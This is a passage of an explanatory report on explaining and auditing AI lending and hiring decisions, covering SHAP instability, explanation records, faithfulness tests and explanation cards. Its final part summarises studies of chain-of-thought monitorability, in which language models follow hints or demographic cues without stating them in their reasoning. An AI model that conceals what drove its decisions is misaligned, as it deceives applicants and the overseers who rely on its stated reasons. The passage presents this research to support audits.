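For pairs that fail the test, the paper proposes DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). The bank trains 25 or more models, averages the scores they give each feature and reports features as tied if it can't separate them. Averaging versions 4.2 and 4.3 would give each feature 5 points. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, averaging raised a measure of stability under retraining from 0.339 to 0.925 on the breast cancer data. On California house prices, where stability was already high, the measure rose only from 0.97 to 0.98.

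The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. Keeping the chance of a wrong order to 5% takes 2.71 × (*σ*/*Δ*)² models, where *Δ* is the true average difference and *σ* its standard deviation across models. For the closest pair in the breast cancer data, that is about 120 models. With 25, the order still flipped 30% of the time. The paper reports no flips with 50, but the experiment trained only 50 models, so there was probably no second set to compare them with. An adaptive version, which trains more models only for doubtful pairs, would need about 12 on average by the paper's estimate.

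Besides spending more time on training, the bank has to keep every model that went into an averaged explanation so that it can repeat the explanation later. The average also describes a model that the bank doesn't use, since version 4.2 gave this applicant scores of 4 and 6, while the averages are 5 and 5. The bank could remove that mismatch by basing its lending decisions on the average of all the models' predictions, because the SHAP scores of an averaged model are the averages of the individual models' scores, but it would then have a more complicated system to document.

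### One version made the decision

A bank can reply that none of this affects the applicant of 14 February 2028, because scores from another version can't make version 4.2's scores false. *The Attribution Impossibility* concedes that a fixed version gives a reproducible ranking.

The reply is right for an individual decision, whose explanation should not be judged by whether it stays the same when the model is retrained. The applicant is entitled to know what the bank "actually applied", in the words of the Court of Justice, and that was version 4.2. An average over 25 models would be a worse answer because 24 of them played no part in the refusal.

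The reply fails when someone uses the scores to draw conclusions about borrowers, such as "missed payments predict default better than debt does." In the correlated data above, one default in each group would reverse that conclusion. The same problem affects research that names the "key predictors" of a disease from a single trained model.

In a discrimination audit, the reply works only for a narrow question. An auditor can examine version 4.1 to find out whether it used the time at an applicant's current address. But an audit usually has to support a conclusion about a system that the bank retrains every January. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the example of a postcode that ranks third in one model and eighth in the next, while income moves the other way. If the two are correlated and about equally important, an audit of one model's ranking is close to a coin flip. The auditor would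 do better to compare approval rates between groups directly and repeat the comparison for each release.

The third case is comparing releases. If the debt payments overtake the missed payment in January 2029, the cause may be noise in the retraining data rather than the change in the economy that a reader would naturally look for. In one of the paper's simulations, with a correlation of 0.9 and slightly more noise in the data at each retraining, the correlation between the first ranking and later ones fell from 1 to 0.18 by round 31. The bank can compare versions 4.2 and 4.3 more reliably by comparing their four percentages directly. For a larger model, it can run both versions on the same stored cases and compare the predictions.

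### When methods disagree about the same model

Fixing the version still leaves the choice of explanation method open. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the numbers that methods assigned to features weren't comparable across methods.

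The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, a sampling version of SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets and eight models. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposing feature rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features, and generally at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of almost zero.

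About two dozen researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they calculate different things. A claim that a feature is "the most important" is therefore incomplete without the name of the method. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. That would reduce some confusion for users, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because two methods can agree and both mislead.

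### How the encoding of a feature changes its score

Software often stores a yes/no answer in two columns, one for "yes" and one for "no". Suppose the bank's software did this for the missed payment, and the model relied equally on both columns. The predictions would stay the same, but SHAP would give 4 points to the debt payments and 3 to each missed-payment column. A chart of the columns would show the debt payments as the main reason. Adding up the points for all columns that belong to one feature restores the missed payment's 6 points.

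In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested how grouping ages into ranges affects explanations. They used census data on 46,144 people in Virginia to predict who earned more than $50,000. Changing the grouping moved age by as many as 20 places in a person's list of reasons. Where age had been the top reason, it often dropped by three to five places. On average, age became more important when there were more, narrower ranges. In a second dataset, about public health insurance, merging the White and Black categories reduced the importance of race to almost zero.

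Some of these changes come from the model rather than from a fault in SHAP. In the main experiments on age, the researchers retrained the model for each grouping, and a model that sees only broad age ranges can make less use of age. But they also found large changes when the model stayed the same. For one person, sorting ages into 12 ranges moved age from first place to fifth. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model. For the bank's model, an auditor would ask why the cut-off for debt payments is 35% and whether the software splits any feature into several columns.

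### Who chooses the explanation?

The party that has to explain its decision makes all these choices. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. An engineer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation available, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that the applicant can't easily contest.

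They argue that the bank can influence the explanation through the explanation method, the method's parameters, the exact shape of the model, and the reference data. In their illustration, four methods emphasised different features when explaining the same prediction by the same boosted-tree model. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so nobody can show that the bank picked the wrong one. They also doubt that reputation will keep the bank honest, because an applicant usually asks only once. They conclude that post-hoc explanations can't achieve their legal purpose in such disputes. They see interpretable or otherwise constrained models as the only solution if the public is unwilling to leave the bank this discretion.

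A compliance team that tries three charts and keeps the one that "looks most sensible" has made a choice in the bank's favour, even if it acted in good faith. Researchers have also shown that a dishonest provider can produce explanations that conceal what its model relies on, so an auditor should never treat the provider's explanations as the only evidence.

However, the conclusion is too broad if it covers every statement about a model. An inspector can run version 4.2 to check whether "We would have approved the loan if your debt payments had been €840 or less" is true. The bank can still choose which true statements to make. It could mention only the missed payment, which the applicant can't undo, and leave out the debt payments, which they might be able to reduce. Bordt and colleagues also wrote about the draft AI Act, before Article 86 existed and before the Court of Justice ruled in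 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

The bank can limit its discretion by choosing the method, settings and encoding before it sees any complaint, recording its reasons in the technical documentation and using the same choices for everyone. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose would also include several SHAP explanations to show how much they vary. A sample card for a refused loan applicant includes advice to save at least 100 marks, with warnings that this holds only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account and that a change of job may alter the result. The provider still writes the card, but an auditor with access to the model can check each sentence.

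### What to record so that someone can repeat an explanation

To reproduce a prediction, you need the model and its inputs. To reproduce an attribution, you also need to know which of the choices above were made, because each can change the attribution values while the prediction stays the same.

| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, release of the feature code and encoded inputs | Version 4.3 gives 6 and 4 instead of 4 and 6 |
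| Which columns belong to which feature, and how the bank combined their scores | The missed payment appears as two reasons with 3 points each |
| Method, variant and software release | LIME gives 4.7 and 6.7 |
| Scale of the output explained | On the log-odds scale that many tree models use, 4 and 6 become about 0.5 and 0.8 |
| Copy of the reference data | Other reference data can reverse the order |
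| Number of samples and random seed | Sampled scores change from run to run |
| For an average, every model in it and the rule for ties | Nobody can recalculate the average |
| Who chose the method, when and why | An auditor can't tell whether the choice came before the complaint |
| Text or chart that the applicant received | The bank can't show what it told the applicant |

Suppose the bank had sent the refused applicant the letter with the two scores, and the applicant asks about it again in March 2029. If an employee runs the attribution software on the live model, the debt payments get 6 points and the missed payment gets 4, which contradicts the letter. With the records in the table, the employee can load version 4.2 with the original settings and reproduce the letter's scores of 4 for the debt payments and 6 for the missed payment.

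## Testing an explanation before relying on it

A bank that keeps all these settings can reproduce its scores of 4 and 6 for years, but it can reproduce a misleading explanation as easily as a good one. The bank therefore has to test whether its explanations are accurate, preferably before sending the first letter.

### Six checks, in order

Each check depends on the ones before it. Testing whether scores describe version 4.2 is pointless if the software has loaded version 4.1. The Act sets no pass marks, so the bank has to choose its own and should write them down before it sees any results.

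| Check | Measure | Failure | What a pass doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the question and the reader | One written question, such as "What could this applicant change to get the loan?" | The explanation answers another question | That the answer is true |
| Reproduce the output | Replay of the stored version on the stored inputs | Any difference in inputs, score or decision | That the explanation fits the model |
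| Change the inputs | Gap between the result the explanation implies and the model's actual result | A wrong decision, or a gap above the bank's limit | That untested changes work the same way |
| Repeat the run and try similar cases | Range of each score | The reasons change although the model's output hardly does | That the explanation is faithful |
| Randomise the model | Similarity of the explanations before and after | They stay much the same | That the explanation of the real model is correct |
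| State where the explanation holds | Inputs, versions and dates for which the bank has checked it | A case inside the stated range contradicts it | That the range is wide enough to be useful |

The letter with "missed payment +6, debt payments +4" already fails the first check, because it doesn't tell the applicant what to change.

### Changing the inputs

To test faithfulness, the bank uses the explanation to predict the model's outputs, then runs the model to check them. For lower debt payments, subtracting that letter's scores from 14% gives a predicted risk of 10%. Version 4.2 instead gives 8% and the opposite decision, so the letter fails this check too.

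The employee who runs this test should change the amounts on the application form rather than switch a "yes" to a "no", so that the test also covers the feature code. €840 is a particularly good amount to test because it is exactly 35% of €2,400, where a small rounding error in the code could produce the wrong answer.

A model with 300 features needs a statistical version of the test. For a few hundred past applicants, the bank replaces the five highest-scoring features with values from other applicants and measures how much the output changes. It then does the same with five features picked at random. If replacing the top five changes the output no more than replacing the random five, the ranking has failed the test.

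Passing this test is limited evidence that an explanation is accurate. In version 4.2, removing the missed payment lowers the risk by 8 points and removing the debt problem lowers it by 6. Scores of 6 and 4 would pass because they rank the two factors correctly, but subtracting either score from the risk gives the wrong result. Replacing values can also create applicants who could not exist.

### Repeated runs and similar cases

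If the explanation method uses random samples, the bank can run it 20 times on the same case with different seeds. If two features swap places between runs, the bank should not rank them in its letter.

For similar cases, Günther and colleagues give a precise condition. The provider chooses a region around the case *x*₀ and a tolerance ε for each feature. The SHAP scores are locally stable if, for every feature *j* and every case *x* in the region:

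$$|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x_0)|\le\varepsilon_j$$

The scores always add up to the output minus a fixed average, so if each score varies by no more than its tolerance, the output can vary by no more than the sum of the tolerances. Therefore, wherever the output jumps, at least one score has to jump too.

Two applicants each earn €2,400 and have a missed payment, but one pays €840 a month on debts and the other pays €841. Compared with someone who has neither problem, the first gets 0 points for debt and 4 for the missed payment, while the second gets 4 and 6. One more euro in monthly debt payments therefore raises the score for the missed payment by half. SHAP accurately reflects a step in version 4.2, and a smoother explanation would be less faithful to the model. The bank should attribute such a jump to the explanation only if the model's output hardly changed. Otherwise the jump reflects how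 the model works, and the bank may want to ask whether one euro should matter so much.

A vague explanation can also easily pass a stability test. The bank's letter about "your financial situation", for example, passes because it is identical for everyone.

Günther and colleagues prove that locally stable SHAP scores are informative about how the model treats other people, but the guarantee is modest. For outputs between 0 and 1, the tolerances need only add up to less than the output, or to less than 1 minus the output. If an applicant's predicted risk is 14%, tolerances totalling 50 percentage points would qualify. The scores would then show only that similar applicants have a predicted risk of at most 64%, which is of no use to a bank with a cut-off of 10%.

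### Explaining a model that has learned nothing

For the randomised-model check, the bank shuffles the outcomes of its 10,000 past loans, so that each borrower gets someone else's repayment history, and retrains the model. All four groups now have a default rate of about 5.5%. Both features should therefore score close to 0, usually within about 1.5 points. The bank should repeat the shuffle several times, because one random model can resemble the real one by chance.

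If the software still reports scores of 4 and 6, it is not explaining the model it was given. It may be reading a stored copy of version 4.2, or its reasons may come from a fixed template. The check comes from research on image classifiers, where some explanation methods highlighted nearly the same parts of a picture after researchers replaced the trained network's weights with random numbers.

A method can pass the shuffle test and still be wrong about the real model. Conditional SHAP would correctly give every feature a score near 0 after the shuffle, but for version 4.2 it would attribute 2.4 points to the "moved recently" column, which that version does not use.

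### Counterfactual explanations

To find a **counterfactual explanation**, such as the sentence about €840 in the bank's letter, software usually looks for the smallest change in the inputs that reverses the decision. If *r(x)* is the predicted risk for inputs *x*, and *d* measures the distance from the applicant's actual inputs *x*₀, the search is:

$$x_C=\arg\min_x\; d(x,x_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r(x)<10\%$$

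The refused applicant has at least three options: cut monthly debt payments by €60, raise monthly income by about €172, or wait until after 1 March 2028. Which change is "smallest" depends on how many euros the bank treats as equal to a day's wait, and there is no mathematical way to decide that. If the bank lists all three, the applicant can choose between them.

Search software such as DiCE starts from random points, so it may suggest lower payments in one run and a higher income in the next. This is less worrying than two contradictory rankings because both suggestions can be true, and running the model once is enough to check each one.

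Applicants usually read more into a counterfactual than it states. The loan applicant who follows a bank's advice for two years, in the example from Günther and colleagues, is 32 and wants to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She relies on some or all of the following assumptions:

- **Monotonicity:** saving more than $14,000 would also work.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the advice survives small changes in other inputs, such as being two years older.
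- **Stability around the input:** the same change would work for applicants similar to her.

Both stability conditions use a box, meaning a range for every input. One requires the bank to approve everyone in a box around the suggested case. The other requires it to refuse everyone in a box around the actual case, but approve any of them who make the suggested change. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function. This is because such a function can pass through any finite set of points, so knowing that one point is approved gives no information about a random sample of other people. Monotonicity alone doesn't make the counterfactual informative, but either kind of stability does.

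### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose cards that state these conditions in words. If the model is a decision tree, the provider can read the conditions directly from it. The suggested case falls into one of the tree's leaves, where everyone gets the same result, and the boundaries of that leaf are the limits of the advice.

The South German Credit card that advises saving 100 marks also states that housing and other loans make no difference. It mentions age only where it states that applicants under 26.5 years with no checking account and savings below 100 marks get the same refusal and the same advice. A 26-year-old who needs a year to save the money can't tell whether the advice will still work at 27, the same problem that the 32-year-old's plan illustrates. The general warning that "other features" may alter the decision is too vague to help.

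A second card, for a model that predicts income, suggests a master's degree and 32 hours of work a week instead of 25, but guarantees the result only if the person's education does not exceed a master's. Someone who followed the advice but had a doctorate might not get the promised result. Such an unexpected limit gives the provider a good reason to look at the model again.

Both cards describe decision trees, which are fairly easy to inspect. For a model that is harder to inspect, the provider can test random cases within the stated range. If 300 cases show no exception, the provider can be 95% confident that exceptions make up no more than about 1% of the cases sampled from. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation holds for any one applicant.

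### When the card warns against its own plot

The card for SHAP is more technical. It is meant for readers like the doctor who misread the plot of scores for age. To check whether such a plot can be trusted, the provider does the following:

1. It finds the 50 patients most similar to this one and notes the range of values they cover.
2. It plots their SHAP scores for age and fits a line through them.
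3. For each patient, it changes only the age, within that range, and records how the prediction moves.
4. It draws dotted lines around the largest and smallest movements.

If the dotted lines lie close together, as they do in the main sample card, the plot roughly shows how age affects the prediction. For the patient whose prediction falls with age, the dotted lines are far apart, so the doctor can see from the card that the plot should not be used.

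Both examples come from the same model, a set of 100 small boosted trees. A provider therefore can't approve SHAP plots for a model once and rely on them for every patient.

Two choices in the card are open to dispute. Günther and colleagues set no limit on how far apart the dotted lines can be. The "similar" patients in the sample card are also men aged 29 to 62, a range a doctor might consider too broad to be local. A smaller region would be more relevant but contain fewer patients.

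As of October 2026, no user study had tested whether the cards prevent misreadings, and Günther and colleagues leave this to future work. The closest evidence they cite is a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues, which found that lay people understand counterfactuals more easily when they are stated as ranges rather than single points. The SHAP card has no comparable support, and a busy doctor may well look at the rising dots and skip the dotted lines.

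### A card for the refused applicant

The bank's card could read:

> Your application scored 14%, and we refuse applications that score 10% or more. If you reduced your monthly debt payments from €900 to €840, they would be 35% of your income, your score would be 8% and we would approve the loan. Lower payments or a higher income would also work. This advice would no longer apply if your income fell below €2,400 while your payments stayed at €840. With payments of €800, your income could fall to €2,286. If your income and debt payments stay the same, your score will be 6% after 1 March 2028, provided you miss no other payment. Your age and savings do not affect the score. This advice applies to version 4.2 of our model and our current limit of 10%. We plan to update the model in January 2029 and may change the limit before then, so we recommend checking with us before you reapply.

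The sentence about €800 is needed because €840 fails both stability conditions. The first requires approval to hold if the suggested values change slightly in any direction, but at €840 losing one euro of income would bring back the refusal. The second requires the same change to work for similar applicants, and a cut of €60 does not. Someone with the same income who pays €910 would end up at €850, or 35.4% of income, and still be refused.

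A cut of €100 is stable in both ways. It works for everyone with a missed payment, an income between €2,350 and €2,450, and debt payments between €880 and €920. The smallest change that gets the loan is not the best advice, because it leaves the applicant at the edge of approval.

The warning about January 2029 also matters because the bank's plan lets each percentage move by up to two points. The 8% could become 10%, and the bank would refuse the same applicant again. Version 4.3 in fact gave 6%, but nobody could have promised that in February 2028.

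### Can a compliance score replace these tests?

A provider might hope to skip all this by choosing a method that scores well against the Act. Sovrano and colleagues offer such scores for ten methods. They sort the properties that they think each provision requires into up to three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The score averages the *n* groups that apply:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{groups}}\frac{\sum_s\lambda_s q_s}{\sum_s\lambda_s}$$

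Here *q* is a method's rating for a property on a scale of 1 to 5, divided by 5. The weight λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for an optional one and 0.5 for a partly required one. A method gets no score if it works at the wrong level, for example if it explains only single cases when Article 11 calls for a description of the whole model.

For Article 86, SHAP's two ratings of 5 for faithfulness convert to a value of 1, its ratings of 4 for stability and resistance to manipulation convert to 0.8, and its rating of 3 for brevity converts to 0.6. The average of these three values is 0.80. SHAP also ranks first for the other provisions, ahead of Anchors, which finds short if-then rules, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP scores to build a set of rules.

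Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings held. They did not vary the ratings. They had assigned these by comparing methods in the literature, and had changed every rating that ChatGPT proposed. The last two columns below show SHAP's scores recalculated with lower ratings, with the other methods' scores unchanged.

| Provision | SHAP | Runner-up | SHAP with stability rated 3 | SHAP with stability and resistance to manipulation rated 2 |
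|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Article 11 | 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

One point less for stability costs SHAP the lead for Article 11. With both ratings at 2, it leads for none of the provisions.

The 4 for stability is hard to defend. Sovrano and colleagues define stability as similar explanations for similar cases, but they justify the rating by noting that the scores are usually stable "for a fixed model and input", which describes repeated runs on one case. Günther and colleagues plot patients of almost the same age whose scores for age have opposite signs, and Hwang and colleagues moved age from first place to fifth without changing the model. For resistance to manipulation, LIME gets a 1 and SHAP a 4, although Günther and colleagues cite work in which Slack and colleagues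 fooled both. There may be good reasons to rate SHAP higher than LIME, but SHAP's lead depends on the size of that gap.

A single rating for an explanation method is inadequate because the method's reliability depends on the model. SHAP is exact and easy to interpret for an additive model but can mislead badly for a deep random forest. The provider therefore has to test the method on the model it will use, though ratings can still help it draw up a shortlist of methods.

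### What financial supervisors say they accept

Banks often ask which method their supervisor will accept. In their published statements, supervisors describe good practice but don't approve any method or set a pass mark for faithfulness or stability.

The fullest discussion is *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). It lists the known weaknesses of explanation methods: their explanations can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading, they may not hold for a wider population, and there is no agreed measure for checking them. The paper, which is not BIS policy, suggests that regulators may need to require several explanation methods for a complex model, and stricter standards of explanation where a decision affects customers or a mistake would be expensive.

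Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would also let a bank use a model that falls slightly short of those standards if it performs clearly better than simpler ones. In return, the bank might have to test frequently that its outputs are stable and repeatable, involve outside testers, and be ready to switch the model off quickly. These safeguards are a reasonable way to manage the bank's own risk, but a refused applicant learns nothing from stable outputs, and a financial supervisor's waiver would not cancel the applicant's rights under Article 86 or the GDPR.

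The paper suggests that counterfactuals may suit consumers better than technical explanations. In its example, a mortgage applicant learns that 15% less debt would have been enough for approval. It also quotes a less helpful example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in which SHAP is used to tell a customer that driving history had a "40% impact" on the premium. The customer can't tell what the 40% is a share of, or whether a year without accidents would lower the price. The association also wants insurers to recognise the limits of such tools and to consider simpler models where the risks are high.

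The European Banking Authority's position in the BIS paper dates from 2023 and concerns models that banks use to calculate their capital. The authority asks banks to balance performance against explainability and avoid unnecessary complexity. Banks told the authority that they used counterfactuals, among other methods.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has mostly reported what banks do. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) summarises workshops with 13 banks, most of which used explainability tools to monitor their models. None let a model keep learning after deployment, so an explanation can at least describe a fixed version of the model. A few banks seemed unable to see fully how some of their models reached results.

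According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), six banks called their credit-scoring AI fully explainable and three called it partly explainable. These are self-assessments, and the banks did not agree on what "explainable" means. Some could name the factors behind an output but not describe the process in detail. Banks may therefore have rated similar systems differently.

The ECB has firmer expectations for capital models. Its revised guide, published in July 2025, clarifies how banks may use machine learning in these models (ECB, 2025). According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), the aim is for models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models* reports that a later revision keeps the section on machine learning.

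A bank can't use the ECB's approval of a capital model as proof that its letters to applicants comply with the AI Act. The ECB told the banks in its workshops that it will not assess compliance with the Act, because it is not the market surveillance authority.

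## Systems built on large language models

So far the model has received named inputs, such as whether an applicant has missed payments. A **large language model**, which produces text one piece at a time, can read a whole document instead. Suppose the bank advertises for a loan officer in April 2028. A rented language model reads each CV alongside the job description, writes out its reasoning and recommends an interview or a rejection. Annex III covers software that filters job applications. The bank built this system for its own use, so it is again both provider and deployer.

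Nobody can list this system's features in advance, because any word in a CV may affect the recommendation. The supplier runs the model on its own computers, so the bank has no model file to fingerprint or store, and the supplier can change or withdraw the model. The same CV can get "interview" at 10:00 and "reject" at 10:05, because the software chooses each piece of text partly at random.

### What to record in place of features

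The bank has to record all of the model's inputs and outputs. These include the **prompt**, which is the complete text the model receives, and any documents that a search added to it. They also include any **tool calls**, which are requests the model sends to other software, such as a register of professional qualifications.

| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, with standing instructions and job description | The bank can't show what it told the model to look for |
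| CV text exactly as the model received it | Nobody notices that the conversion from PDF lost a column |
| Retrieved documents, their order and the search query | The same search later returns other documents |
| Tool calls, with request, response and time | The register has changed its entry since then |
| Dated model identifier | The name "latest" now refers to another model |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and random seed | Nobody knows how much chance was involved |
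| Intermediate outputs, such as notes, scores and reasoning text | The bank can't find the step where a mistake began |

If the model compares several CVs in one prompt, the other candidates' CVs and their order are inputs too.

Even a complete record may not allow an exact replay. Mahale cites a measurement in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts at a **temperature** of zero, a setting that should remove chance by making the software always take the most likely next piece of text. The texts were identical only for the first 102 pieces. The supplier's servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly affects the calculations. Special software reduced the 80 texts to one, but a customer who rents a model normally can't install it.

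The bank should replay a decision many times and count how often the recorded result appears. If 38 of 100 replays end in "reject", a recorded rejection is unsurprising. If none do, the supplier has probably changed the model, or the record is incomplete.

### What the model's supplier must disclose

The rented model is a **general-purpose AI model**, one that can do many different tasks and that other companies build into their own systems. The European Commission's *Article 53* (as consolidated in July 2026) requires the model's provider to keep documentation up to date and make it available to those companies. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act.

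The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents of the model's documentation. The provider must describe the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, along with the format and maximum size of its inputs. Where applicable, the provider must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it curated them. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can show compliance by following a code of practice. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers this documentation.

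The bank also needs error rates for reading CVs, results by sex or ethnic origin, and advance notice of changes to the model, none of which these minimum contents include. Nor can the bank tell from the type and origin of the training data whether the model learned from the hiring decisions of biased employers. The bank could argue that it is entitled to more because it can't meet its own obligations without this information. The supplier could reply that the same provision protects its trade secrets. The bank should settle these points in its supplier agreement under Article 25, and it still has to test the model on its own task.

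Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public do not have to supply this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. A bank that uses such a model may get less information but can store the model file, which makes later testing much easier.

### The model's own reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a **chain of thought**, before giving an answer. This text looks like an explanation of the answer, and *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of 1,000 papers using the technique treated it as a way to interpret the model.

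The usual test is to ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, researchers check whether its text acknowledges the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning text referred to the hint but the final answer didn't. In another 11.8%, neither did.

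An employer that saved only the final answers would have had an acknowledgment in about a third of those cases, compared with 88% if it had also saved the reasoning text. Saving that text is therefore worthwhile, although some suppliers give customers only a summary of it.

These rates depend on the grading method. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models. One grading method found that 69.7% of responses acknowledged the hint, and another found 82.6%.

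In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested decisions much closer to the bank's. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as a name or pronoun. A factor counted as unstated if it shifted decisions significantly but was cited in the reasoning for no more than 30% of the pairs that received different decisions. On 1,336 CVs, five of the seven models had an unstated preference for women, and five had one for candidates with names associated with Black people. The shifts were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points.

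A loan test shows how convincing a model's stated reasons can be. Changing one sentence about religion moved Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications. In one pair of applications that differed only in that sentence, the model rejected one, calling the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, but found in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who read either explanation alone would have had no reason to suspect that religion affected the decision.

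How information reaches the model also matters. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, for example on politics. Every model received the same wording in the user's message in some runs and in the result of a tool call in others.

When the preference came through a tool, all 15 models were more likely to adopt it without recording that decision, by 3 to 21 points. They also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from a raw document. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between the two arrangements in seven models and widened it in four. The experiment did not involve job candidates, but the bank's system may fetch CVs as raw documents through a tool, so its reasoning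 texts could have both weaknesses.

### Where stated reasons still help

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) finds that part of the apparent unfaithfulness of chain-of-thought text comes from leaving factors out, which is different from making them up. An incomplete explanation may still be useful, but it won't help a rejected candidate if the missing factor was the decisive one.

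The best evidence that a model's written reasoning is useful comes from tests with clues that are harder to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models maths problems that were too difficult for them, along with clues to the answers. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) covers 21,272 runs in which the models could use the clue only by writing out intermediate steps. The text plausibly hid both the steps and the clue in only three of those runs. METR had prompted the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

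Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, compared simple and complex hints on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them 3 to 38 percentage points more often than chance would explain, and GPT-5.5 had the highest figure. When the models had to calculate what the hint meant, most figures fell close to zero, and GPT-5.5's fell to 5 points.

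A model may need several steps to work out whether a candidate's jobs add up to five years of lending experience. If it writes out those steps and counts an overlapping year twice, a recruiter can find the mistake by checking the CV. But a model can react to a name or the word "women's" without such steps, so its written reasoning is least reliable for many of the factors that discrimination law covers. A recruiter can use that reasoning to find errors, but not to show that a factor played no part.

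A new model version may also disclose more or less than the old one. Dhoot and colleagues found that in one family of models, of the answers that followed a hint, the share that concealed it rose from 43% to 57% between two stages of training. The bank should repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

### Token attributions and internal tracing

A **token** is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Token attribution methods, such as deletion and integrated gradients, score each token by its contribution to the output. They share the weaknesses of other feature attributions, and text adds new ones. Suppose "women's" appears in two lines of a CV, and one occurrence lowers the chance of an interview as much as two. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the output, so the deletion method gives both a score of 0.

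The model's reasoning text also complicates token scores, because it is part of the input by the time the model produces the word "reject". The highest scores may go to a phrase the model wrote itself, such as "limited leadership experience", with little indication of which part of the CV led to it. Integrated gradients requires access to the model's internal calculations, which a bank renting a model rarely has. The bank can use token scores to decide which words to test, but should not give candidates the scores as reasons for its decision.

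*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) works with whole records rather than tokens. A language model reads the steps that led to an action and picks the one that first supplied the relevant information, not those that only repeated it. This could help the bank trace a false statement to its source document. The paper does not claim to identify causes inside the model that took the action.

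Researchers can trace a model's internal computation by looking for the components that produce a behaviour, then altering them or switching them off to see whether the behaviour changes. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work of this kind, which found that internal representations of demographic traits caused biases similar to those in their own tests. This is stronger evidence than the model's own account because the researchers intervene in the model itself.

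However, the conclusions can depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Mahale reports a companion study of seven such choices, including how to switch off a component. In that study, 73.2% of the pairs of defensible analyses led to different claims. The bank also couldn't repeat such an analysis on a rented model. For now, these methods suit a supplier investigating a pattern of bias better than an employer explaining one rejection.

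### One word in a CV, tested 400 times

On 12 April 2028, the model recommends rejecting a candidate, and a recruiter confirms it. The candidate's CV contains the line "Treasurer, women's football club". The reasoning text mentions limited leadership experience but not the club. The bank can change the CV and run the system again to see whether the recommendation changes.

To find out whether "women's" mattered, the bank deletes the word and runs the original and edited versions 200 times each with the same prompt, model and settings. It alternates between the two so that any change on the supplier's side affects both. It also runs a third version that replaces football with another sport, to see how much the results vary after a change that shouldn't matter.

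| Line in the CV | Interview | Reject | Interview rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer, women's football club | 124 | 76 | 62% |
| Treasurer, football club | 152 | 48 | 76% |
| Treasurer, women's hockey club | 128 | 72 | 64% |

The word lowers the interview rate by 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 23. The 2-point difference for hockey could easily be due to chance.

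Running each version only once would have been almost useless. At these rates, the two results would have matched 56% of the time, and the word would have appeared to help 15% of the time.

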